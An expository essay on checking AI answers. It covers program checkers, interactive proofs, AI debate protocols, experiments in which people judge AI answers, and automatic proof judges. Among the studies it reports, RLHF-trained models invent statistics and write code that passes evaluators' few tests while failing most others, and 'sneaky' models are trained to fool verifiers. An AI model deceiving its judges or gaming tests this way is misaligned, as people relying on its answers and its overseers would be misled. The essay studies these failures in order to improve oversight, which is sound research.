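Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this way of checking into a general theory in 1989. Their *program checker* receives a program *P*, an input and *P*'s output for that input. It may also run *P* on other inputs. If *P* is correct on every input, the checker almost always accepts. If *P*'s output for the given input is wrong, the checker almost always reports a fault. If *P* is right about this input but wrong about others, the checker may either accept or report a fault, since it only has to check one output.

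Their best-known example concerns networks of points and lines. Suppose *P* says that two networks *G* and *H* are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. That's a "there is none" claim, and nobody knows a short certificate that works in every case. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose *G* or *H*, shuffles the labels of the chosen network and asks *P* whether the result is the same network as *G*. If *G* and *H* really are different, a correct program can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no trace of the coin toss, and *P* can do no better than guess. Twenty correct replies by luck have a probability below one in a million. (If *P* says instead that the networks are the same, the checker uses further questions to extract a relabelling, and tests it directly.)

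With *certifying algorithms*, the program itself has to provide a certificate with every output. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer described the approach in a 2011 survey. Mehlhorn and Näher had built a widely used software library. Their program once reported that a network could not be drawn without lines crossing, and a user sent them a drawing of it with no crossings. A certifying version returns such a drawing if one exists, and otherwise identifies one of two small patterns in the network, either of which makes such a drawing impossible.

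The greatest common divisor is a simpler example. Suppose a program claims that 18 is the largest number that divides both 252 and 198. A user can check that 18 divides both, but a larger number might too. If the program also gives the multipliers 4 and −5, the user can compute 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide this combination, so no common divisor can be larger than 18.

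Neither method shows that the program is correct. It may have many faults that appear only on other inputs, so each new output needs its own check. Checking outputs one at a time suits language models, because nobody has proved that a model as a whole is correct, or even specified what that would mean.

### Questioning a stronger prover

The checker in the network example learned something it couldn't have worked out on its own. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, generalised this into *interactive proofs*. A *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier*, which has only polynomial time but can toss coins and ask questions. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives two conditions the verifier must meet. *Completeness* means that it almost always accepts a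 true claim from the honest prover, so the acceptance rate *a* is close to 1. *Soundness* means that it almost always rejects a false claim, whatever strategy the prover follows, so the acceptance rate *f* is close to 0.

These conversations can establish much more than certificates seem able to. Suppose the claim is that a logical formula with *n* variables has no solution. The verifier rewrites the formula as a polynomial that equals 1 at a solution and 0 at every other combination of zeros and ones. The claim then becomes that the polynomial's values over all 2ⁿ combinations add up to 0.

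The prover sends a polynomial in one variable that should give that sum with the first variable left open. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random number, modulo a large prime, for the first variable. They repeat the procedure with one variable fewer. If the original total was false, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass this check. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so after the random choice the prover's next total is almost certainly false too. Once every variable has a number, the verifier evaluates the original polynomial once, without the prover's help, and detects any false total that remains.

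Adi Shamir extended this method in 1992 and proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that the questions with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need exponential time. Later work made such proofs practical for ordinary calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes *doubly-efficient* interactive proofs, in which the prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less time than repeating the calculation would take.

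In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed *self-proving models*, in which a trained model acts as the prover. The model gives an answer and then has to convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. It only needs to succeed on most questions of the kind it was trained for, but soundness must hold for every question and every prover. Developers can train such a model on conversations that the verifier accepted, or reward it when the verifier accepts. The researchers proved that the first method works under idealised assumptions about learning. They also trained a small model to give greatest common divisors along with the multipliers that certify them.

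Training a model to get its answers accepted usually rewards it for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. A sound verifier has hardly any, so more training can only produce more correct answers or more rejections. Such a verifier is hard to find. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that self-proving models are for calculations that already have an interactive proof. Computing a greatest common divisor has such a proof, but giving advice about a legal contract doesn't.

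### Debate, when the answer depends on human judgement

The contract poses a problem beyond vagueness. In the protocol for logical formulas, the verifier replaces the zeros and ones with random numbers such as 7,313, which works because the formula is written down. A person can say whether a clause is clear, but can't say what the verdict would be if its clarity were 7,313. Theorists model such a person as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but whose workings can't be examined. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems on interactive proofs, including IP = PSPACE, do not hold in general once calculations may consult a black box.

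Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) get around this in *AI safety via debate* by adding a second prover. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. The debate is zero-sum, but the systems may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. Bob challenges her before a judge, and she has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. She then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only some addition and one primality test, which takes far less time than counting all the primes.

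Irving and colleagues prove that debate can decide any question in PSPACE, given optimal play and a suitable polynomial-time judge. A judge working alone can decide only questions in P. With one debater to supply an answer, the judge can decide questions in NP, and each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for all" to the questions the judge can decide. To support a claim that something does not exist, a debater challenges the opponent to produce an example, which would win the opponent the debate.

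But the less capable Bob is, the less we can infer from his silence. From 1939 until July 2026, a debater could have claimed that the Jacobian conjecture held in three dimensions and challenged any opponent to produce a counterexample, and none would have succeeded. Irving and colleagues explicitly assume that in such debates it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also doubt whether people can follow a long argument or judge it without favouring what they already believe, and only trials with human judges can show whether they can. Their own experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. When the classifier saw six pixels of each handwritten digit, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

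A liar can exploit the assumption. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and says of each interval that it contains no factor. A fast test tells Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her statements is false. To identify which one, he would have to find a factor, and much encryption is secure only if nobody can do that. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

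#### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge, so she can't hide an error in a step that nobody can evaluate. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the argument has *T* steps, an honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps of work, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

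People don't always give the same verdict, so a second version lets Alice state probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, she reviews studies on caffeine and learning and leaves one out because, she says, 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The theorem for this version requires that small changes in people's verdicts don't add up to a big change in the conclusion. The number of human judgements is still constant, but it runs to millions. With the most convenient settings, the printed protocol calls for 192 × 150² × log 100 judgements to settle one objection. That is too many to be practical, but the constants come from a proof that may be far from optimal.

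The hardest condition to meet is that the written argument must exist. A person with enough patience must be able to judge every step, and the models must predict those judgements accurately. An experienced engineer's sense that a design will fail may not break down into such steps. The theorem also does not establish what happens if people answer some of the questions wrongly.

#### Estimating instead of finding the error

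*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back the short debates and changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find a false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim to break down further and says whether Bob's probability for it was too high or too low. The debate continues until it reaches a small piece of evidence that a human judges. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is bigger.

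In the example of the false prime, suppose there are ten intervals and the smaller factor lies in exactly one of them. Bob doesn't know which, so he gives each interval a 10% chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know either, so the interval she picks probably contains no factor, and Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that interval into ten again, he will be off by about one point, so she gains little from an error that she can't find herself.

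The theorem shows that an honest Alice can secure a certain minimum score against any Bob. It also shows that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average score low without using much more computation than she does. So once training has brought both systems close to their best strategies, with Alice choosing hers first, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error allowance. This guarantee covers the average over many questions, so it doesn't certify a particular answer the way Freivalds' test does.

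Alice's score is guaranteed only if she can answer every subclaim she uses and her argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. An argument that most studies support a drug is stable with ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do. A long proof in which every line depends on the one before is harder to make stable, and the protocol rejects a correct argument if Alice can't find a stable version. The proven bound on Bob's effort also grows quickly with the number of levels of subclaims, *d*. It includes a factor of ρ²⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, which is about 18 trillion for ρ = 4 and ten levels.

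An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, where the definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired proof. The main theorem from 2023 on debate with fallible judges is somewhat better protected against such errors, because its authors formalised a slightly different version of it in Lean.

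#### Doing without the second debater

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful, and ask what can be verified with a single prover. They cite a proof that no method works for every calculation that consults people. If the result depends on each of a thousand human verdicts being right, the verifier has to check all thousand. But if the result would stay the same even with 1% of the verdicts wrong, a prover has to falsify more than 1% of them to change it, and 460 random spot checks would miss this about once in a hundred times. Most of the paper deals with the problem that later questions may depend on earlier verdicts and the prover could lie about what the questions were.

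Their opening example is a long legal contract, and I think it shows the limits of their method better than its strengths.

A single misplaced comma in a contract or a law can cost millions, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, so a contract may be bad even if 99% of its clauses are sound. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which protects against careless verdicts but doesn't help when the outcome depends on one clause.

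### Is checking easier in general?

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the "verifier's law". In his view, how easily developers can train an AI system to do a task depends on how easily they can verify the results, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He meant tasks with an objective answer, where a program can check many attempts quickly and with little noise, preferably giving a score that shows which of two imperfect attempts is better. *Automation and Validation* quotes an older and shorter version of the idea, that whatever you can validate, you can automate.

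John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, argued in 2022 that verification is not easier than generation in general. People who think it is tend to have NP in mind, but NP contains only questions with easily checked answers, so it can't show that answers are usually easy to check. The halting problem illustrates his point. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Security is similar in practice, because writing a program takes finitely many decisions, while a reviewer has to rule out every possible attack.

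The two positions are compatible, because Wei's law concerns tasks that are easy to verify and Wentworth denies that most tasks are. Together they suggest that AI will improve fastest where people can check its answers, so its successes there are a poor guide to its reliability elsewhere. The Jacobian counterexample is a success of the kind Wei's law predicts, but it is little evidence of how far to trust the same model's legal advice. Goodhart's law still applies where the verifier is only a weak test.

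Whether checking is easier also depends on what the answerer has to deliver. A reviewer who receives only a program may have no way to tell whether it ever stops. If the program comes with a proof that it stops, the reviewer only has to check each step. The proof can be hard to write, which is a reason to have the AI system write it.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in the early 1950s. His theorem covers every property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No method can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

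No method can decide, for every program, whether it sorts every list correctly. Given any program *M*, one can write a program *Q* that first runs *M*, ignores the result and then sorts its list by a standard method. *Q* sorts every list correctly if *M* stops, and returns nothing if *M* runs forever. A method that could decide whether any program sorts correctly could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible. The same construction works for other properties, with small changes.

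The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right verdict on *every* program. It does not rule out all verification of software or AI systems, though people sometimes read it that way. Someone can still prove that a particular program sorts correctly, and programmers have done so for many sorting programs. Checking such a proof is much easier than finding one, because the checker only has to decide whether each step follows the rules. In the example, if *M* does stop, a complete record of its run is a certificate of that.

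A checker of this kind avoids Rice's theorem by rejecting some good programs, such as one that sorts correctly but comes without a valid proof. The theorem rules out only the combination of *f* = 0 and *a* = 1 for all programs, so *f* can be zero as long as *a* may be less than 1. The compilers for many programming languages already work this way on a small scale. They reject any program that they can't show to be free of certain errors, and programmers rewrite harmless code until the compiler accepts it.

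A language model with a fixed maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs. One could in principle test them all, so Rice's theorem isn't the relevant obstacle. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens. No computer will ever test that many, so a guarantee about all of them would have to come from a proof.

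## Experiments in which people judge AI answers

Researchers show people answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones people accept. They have to measure this rate because nobody can prove how often a human reader will accept a wrong answer, in the way that Freivalds could prove how rarely his test accepts a wrong matrix product. The rate depends on who the people are, how much time they have, what they can look up and how the wrong answers were produced.

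### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured this rate before and after a model went through RLHF, the training that rewards answers for pleasing human raters. The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, when it was published, so its figures don't describe current systems.

In the first of two tasks, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked one and argued for it. Thirty-five hired evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, read the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether each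 program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

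| Training run | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted (*f*), before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three runs. Harder questions can't explain the rise in *f*, because the researchers calculated *f* only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After the task-specific run, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

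The untrained model's errors were often easy to spot because it started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, it stuck to one line of argument and invented more convincing evidence. On a question about open-access publishing, it made up statistics to support the wrong answer, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

The programs became harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on tests, and the programs were good at passing simple ones. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clear layout made the error easy to find.

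The researchers had already dropped 10 of 45 candidates for the reading task, including people who blindly agreed with the model, so the evaluators were not especially gullible. But they had only three minutes to check an answer against a 5,000-token passage, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed. They could only search the passage for relevant lines, and even before RLHF they did little better than guess. The experiment therefore can't show how often a careful reader with an hour would accept a wrong answer. It is a better guide to the people whose ratings train chatbots, who may spend only a minute on each answer.

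The programming reward is a bigger weakness. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). But *f* should be expected to rise when a model is trained to pass a few simple tests and then judged by people who write a few simple tests. The reading results don't have this problem, since those reward models learned from human judgements. When the researchers rewarded the models for being right instead, *f* rose much less, so the flawed reward seems to be the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

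### When a model explains its answer

Explanations can mislead people even when nobody has trained the model on that task. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half the claims were true. One true claim was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, or a short verdict and explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those paragraphs.

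Participants were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The explanation also cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to about one. With the explanation, participants judged 87% of claims correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right, but only 35% when it was wrong. People who had no help judged 49% of those same claims correctly.

ChatGPT's own verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so participants would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. Their false acceptance rate was 65%, and by the odds formula, a verdict they accepted had about an 83% probability of being right. A minute of human review raised that probability by only five percentage points. The experiment was small, with 16 people in each group. The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were hard for everyone, and even people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs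 got just 54% of them right.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more tightly controlled comparison. They gave 162 people tables of facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. A model wrote the wrong answers on request, and a researcher edited them to look like the correct ones. For a study in Scotland that used camera traps, for example, the wrong answers were Alberta and drones with thermal cameras. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw a model's explanation of the answer.

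The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
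| Accepted answers that were correct | 89% | 91% | 79% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made different mistakes. People who saw three paragraphs rejected about 16% of the correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain the evidence. People who saw explanations rejected almost no correct answers, but accepted three times as many wrong ones. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

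The 60% figure needs a caveat. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify whatever answer it received. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. People would presumably have accepted fewer wrong answers if the model had tried to find errors. But a chatbot asked to explain an answer it has just given may well produce a similar justification.

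Links to sources seem to protect people from wrong answers better than explanations do. In an experiment that Sunnie Kim and colleagues published in 2025, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies that bear on chatbots offered by companies, hospitals and other organisations. It suggests that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. That would also account for the difference between the paragraphs and the explanations in the table.

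They also point out that nearly all the studies recorded whether people relied on an answer, but few recorded whether people doubted it or tried to check it. When someone rejected a wrong answer, it is often unclear from these studies whether they found the error or merely disliked the answer. Few of the 18 studies tested an organisation's own chatbot on its actual users.

Besides trusting AI too much, people can fail to get a correct answer from a system that can produce one. The review describes a 2026 experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient in a written scenario. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their ordinary resources.

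### Do people notice a bad advisor?

People who can't tell whether a particular answer is right might still learn over time which chatbot to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. One was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

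In the first three experiments, which used GPT-4.5, one group had an assistant that was right on the first four questions, and another had one that was wrong on all four. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation and others never did. The table shows how many switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

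| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

In the last two rows, the assistant was always wrong on the fifth question, so the percentages there are false acceptance rates. People learned to trust a good assistant more than a bad one only when they got feedback. The gap between 38% and 48% may be due to chance. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when people found out that the assistant had been wrong, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as an assistant proved reliable.

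Knowing that the assistant was unreliable didn't always help either. In the first experiment, people who had seen it fail four times rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% of them still adopted its next answer.

The participants could partly tell true answers from false ones. In the third experiment, when the assistant argued against their view in the first four conversations, those who got no feedback accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. However, they didn't conclude that an assistant was bad when they kept rejecting its answers. Their ability to tell the difference also depended on how sure they were at the start. Across the experiments, the assistants were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if the participant had been 90% confident in the opposite answer, but only about one point more persuasive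 at 50%. Confidence is still a poor defence, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to mislead, while those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to mislead.

One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half the size it reached on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, which anyone can check by doubling once. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it abandoned that answer in 54% of conversations. Most of the other questions could not be checked so easily, and on 11 of the 30, no assistant ever abandoned the false answer.

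These conditions were unusually favourable to the assistant. Participants earned nothing for being right, were not supposed to look anything up and had only five short conversations. An ordinary chatbot also doesn't set out to argue for a falsehood, and may admit doubts if asked. The result about feedback probably carries over best to ordinary use, because often nobody tells people afterwards whether a chatbot's answer was right.

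Organisations that can't provide feedback tend to provide warnings, but the evidence in Blanchard and colleagues' review that warnings work is weak. A randomised trial with medical students found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no effect on whether they took its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general, but false claims from an AI system influenced them as much as before. In a third experiment, with 400 people, several measures made participants rely less on bad advice but generally didn't make them better at telling it from good advice. People can accept both good and bad advice less often without much change in the ratio between the two acceptance rates, and that ratio determines how strongly an acceptance indicates that the advice is good. People did get better at spotting errors when they learned where a particular system tends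 to fail.

### Persuasion and truth

Current AI systems are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in thousands of text conversations. In the first study, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points compared with a neutral chat, while members of the public moved them by 4.7. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and had eight paid hours to prepare.

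Much of the advantage came from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, their lead over debaters who had trained against them disappeared. Volume also makes a judge's work harder because there are more claims to check, but the experiment didn't test whether people checked any.

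This study couldn't measure correctness, because a policy proposal has no agreed right answer. The last study, in which AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did, couldn't measure it either. A persuasive system might increase people's acceptance of true and false claims by the same factor. If so, the fact that a claim persuaded someone would be as good evidence of its truth as before. To test this, an experiment has to assign some persuaders to argue for true claims and others to argue for false ones.

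The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared how often GPT-5 and human advisors persuaded people of right and wrong answers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. For human advisors, the rates were 65% and 33%. If true and false advice are equally common, a person who changes their mind after talking to a human has about a 66% chance of being right, compared with 55% after talking to GPT-5. However, this is only one experiment, and the difference between GPT-5's 15-point gap and the humans' 32-point gap was not statistically significant, so it is too early to treat the result as a general rule.

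The human advisors were least convincing when they had to argue for a wrong answer that they believed was wrong, winning only 26% of those conversations. People may be bad at defending what they don't believe, which would help their listeners. A language model might not have the same difficulty.

### Giving the judge an opponent or a clearer solution

Debate is supposed to help by giving someone else a reason to point out errors. Si and colleagues tried the simplest version, in which participants saw one ChatGPT explanation of why a claim was true and another of why it was false. Participants relied less on wrong explanations, but were no more accurate than people who just read the Wikipedia paragraphs. One possible reason is that neither side could reply to the other. ChatGPT's case against the Neptune claim was that several spacecraft must have visited the planet because people had proposed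 future missions, and that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. In a real debate, the other side could have pointed out these errors.

Researchers have tested longer debates mainly on reading comprehension, with judges who can't read the whole text. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate at greater length, and judges chose the right answer more often than when they heard from a single advisor, who might be arguing for the right answer or the wrong one.

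Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. People again judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing one advisor. More persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts in debates, but, as Jones and colleagues note, a more persuasive single advisor had less of an advantage when it was arguing for the truth. Hearing only one system may therefore be a greater danger than the persuasiveness of the systems.

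There are fewer results outside reading comprehension. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a single advisor on a wider range of tasks, but they used weaker language models as judges instead of people. Debate did better than the single advisor. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped most clearly when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and results on other tasks were mixed. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues used human judges and claims about COVID-19 on which many people already had strong opinions, and debate again did better than a single advisor. Jones and colleagues would like to see Khan's format tested on factual questions like theirs, where a single assistant did so much harm.

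Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model wrote solutions in one of two roles. They rewarded it when the verifier accepted a correct solution written in the helpful role or a wrong one written in the sneaky role. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

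The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the verifier, not people, had judged solutions during training. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

But the helpful model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. People also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same process produced a model that was better at fooling them. The verifier is a neural network that can make mistakes, unlike the fixed verifiers used with self-proving models, and nothing guarantees that it would catch a trick that wasn't in its training.

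### Questions that nobody can answer yet

All these false acceptance rates depend on an answer key. The key for the reading questions came from three to five people with no time limit, and the key for claims like the one about Neptune came from Wikipedia. So someone with enough patience could have found every error. In an open problem, the errors that matter most may be ones that patient experts also miss, as they missed the flaw in Baker's proof for about half a century. Nobody can count how many such errors people accept, because the answers that contain them haven't been identified yet.

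The truth's small advantage might also disappear on open problems. A model told to defend a false answer could often have given the right one, and Jones and colleagues point out that it may simply argue better for whatever it would have said anyway. If so, the wrong answer would be the more convincing one on questions that the model gets wrong by itself. The study's human advisors provide some evidence against this, since they argued for the right answer about as successfully when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%). No comparable figures exist for the models, and the debate experiments don't settle the matter, because most of them gave the debaters a text that contained the answer.

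Mathematicians could accept well under 60% of the wrong proofs they read, because they have far more time than crowdworkers, know the subject and care about the result. These experiments can't show what their rate is.

A better estimate would come from asking mathematicians to judge AI proofs before anyone tried to formalise them, then counting how many of the flawed proofs they accepted. This would still cover only proofs that someone later formalised or refuted, so it would miss any flawed proof that everyone believed and nobody formalised.

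## Measurements of automatic judges: other models and test suites

Few people can judge a research proof, and reading one carefully takes them a long time. To save money, developers often have a second language model grade the answer instead or, if the answer is a program, run it on a set of test cases (a test suite) and compare the results with the expected ones. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid about 16 cents per proof for grades from Claude Opus 4.7 and a sixth of a cent for grades from GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download. At these prices, developers can judge millions of answers, as they need to when they train a model or pick the best of many attempts.

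### Models that grade written proofs

These automatic judges are scored against human verdicts. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges labelled AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect and gave written reasons. They marked their verdict as uncertain for fewer than 3% of the proofs. Partway through, the researchers started giving the judges summaries written by the model o4-mini. To check whether the summaries biased the judges, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change.

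Grayzel used 1,000 AI solutions to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each graded by an expert from 0 to 7. A model judge received the problem, a correct reference solution and the AI's solution. Solutions with a grade of at least 6 counted as passes. The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from Grayzel's published figures. The rates for Claude and Gemini come from a sample of only 200 solutions, 143 of which the experts had failed.

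| Judge | Correct proofs accepted (*a*) | Wrong proofs accepted (*f*) | *a*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93% | 17.5% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 18.2% | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 18.2% | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 9.6% | 8.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| At least two of the three open models | 91% | 16.2% | 5.6 |
| All three open models | 78% | 6.8% | 11.4 |

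These rates are much better than those of the crowdworkers and hired evaluators in the experiments with people, although the tasks were different. Some of the false acceptances are also minor, because the judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. A solution that an expert had given a 5 might get a 6 and count as a wrong proof accepted. Even so, the experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three open models accepted.

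The bigger caveat is that the judges had a reference solution, so they could compare an argument with it instead of working out independently whether the argument was valid. Open problems have no reference solution, and Grayzel claims nothing about judging without one. He cites a study by Aaditya Naik and colleagues in which judges had no reference solution and the cheap ones were about 10% less accurate than the best models. With a reference solution, that gap disappeared.

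*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of model judges on university mathematics, reports that some AI solvers "proved" a false statement by claiming that the polynomials in *x* and *y* form a principal ideal domain. This claim is wrong, because in a principal ideal domain some multiple of *x* plus some multiple of *y* would equal 1, since *x* and *y* have no common factor. But any such sum is 0 when *x* and *y* are both 0. Nearly every leading model judge still gave these proofs 0.9 points out of 1.

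Another problem was an "if and only if" statement that is true in only one direction. Some solvers found a counterexample to the false direction, and the judges marked them down for it. One judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, called a solver's insight superior to the flawed problem statement but deducted a tenth of a point on the grounds that the expected answer was probably a proof. A judge that assumes the statement is true will be least useful on open problems, where people often want to find out whether it is.

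Model judges can also accept empty answers, such as an opening phrase that announces a solution with nothing after it. Such a judge has learned features that usually accompany a correct answer, and a model trained on its verdicts could learn to produce only those features.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

The three open models in the table all accepted the same wrong proof in about 45 of 659 cases. If they made their errors independently, this would happen in only about three cases (9.6% × 18.2% × 27.8%, or about 0.5%).

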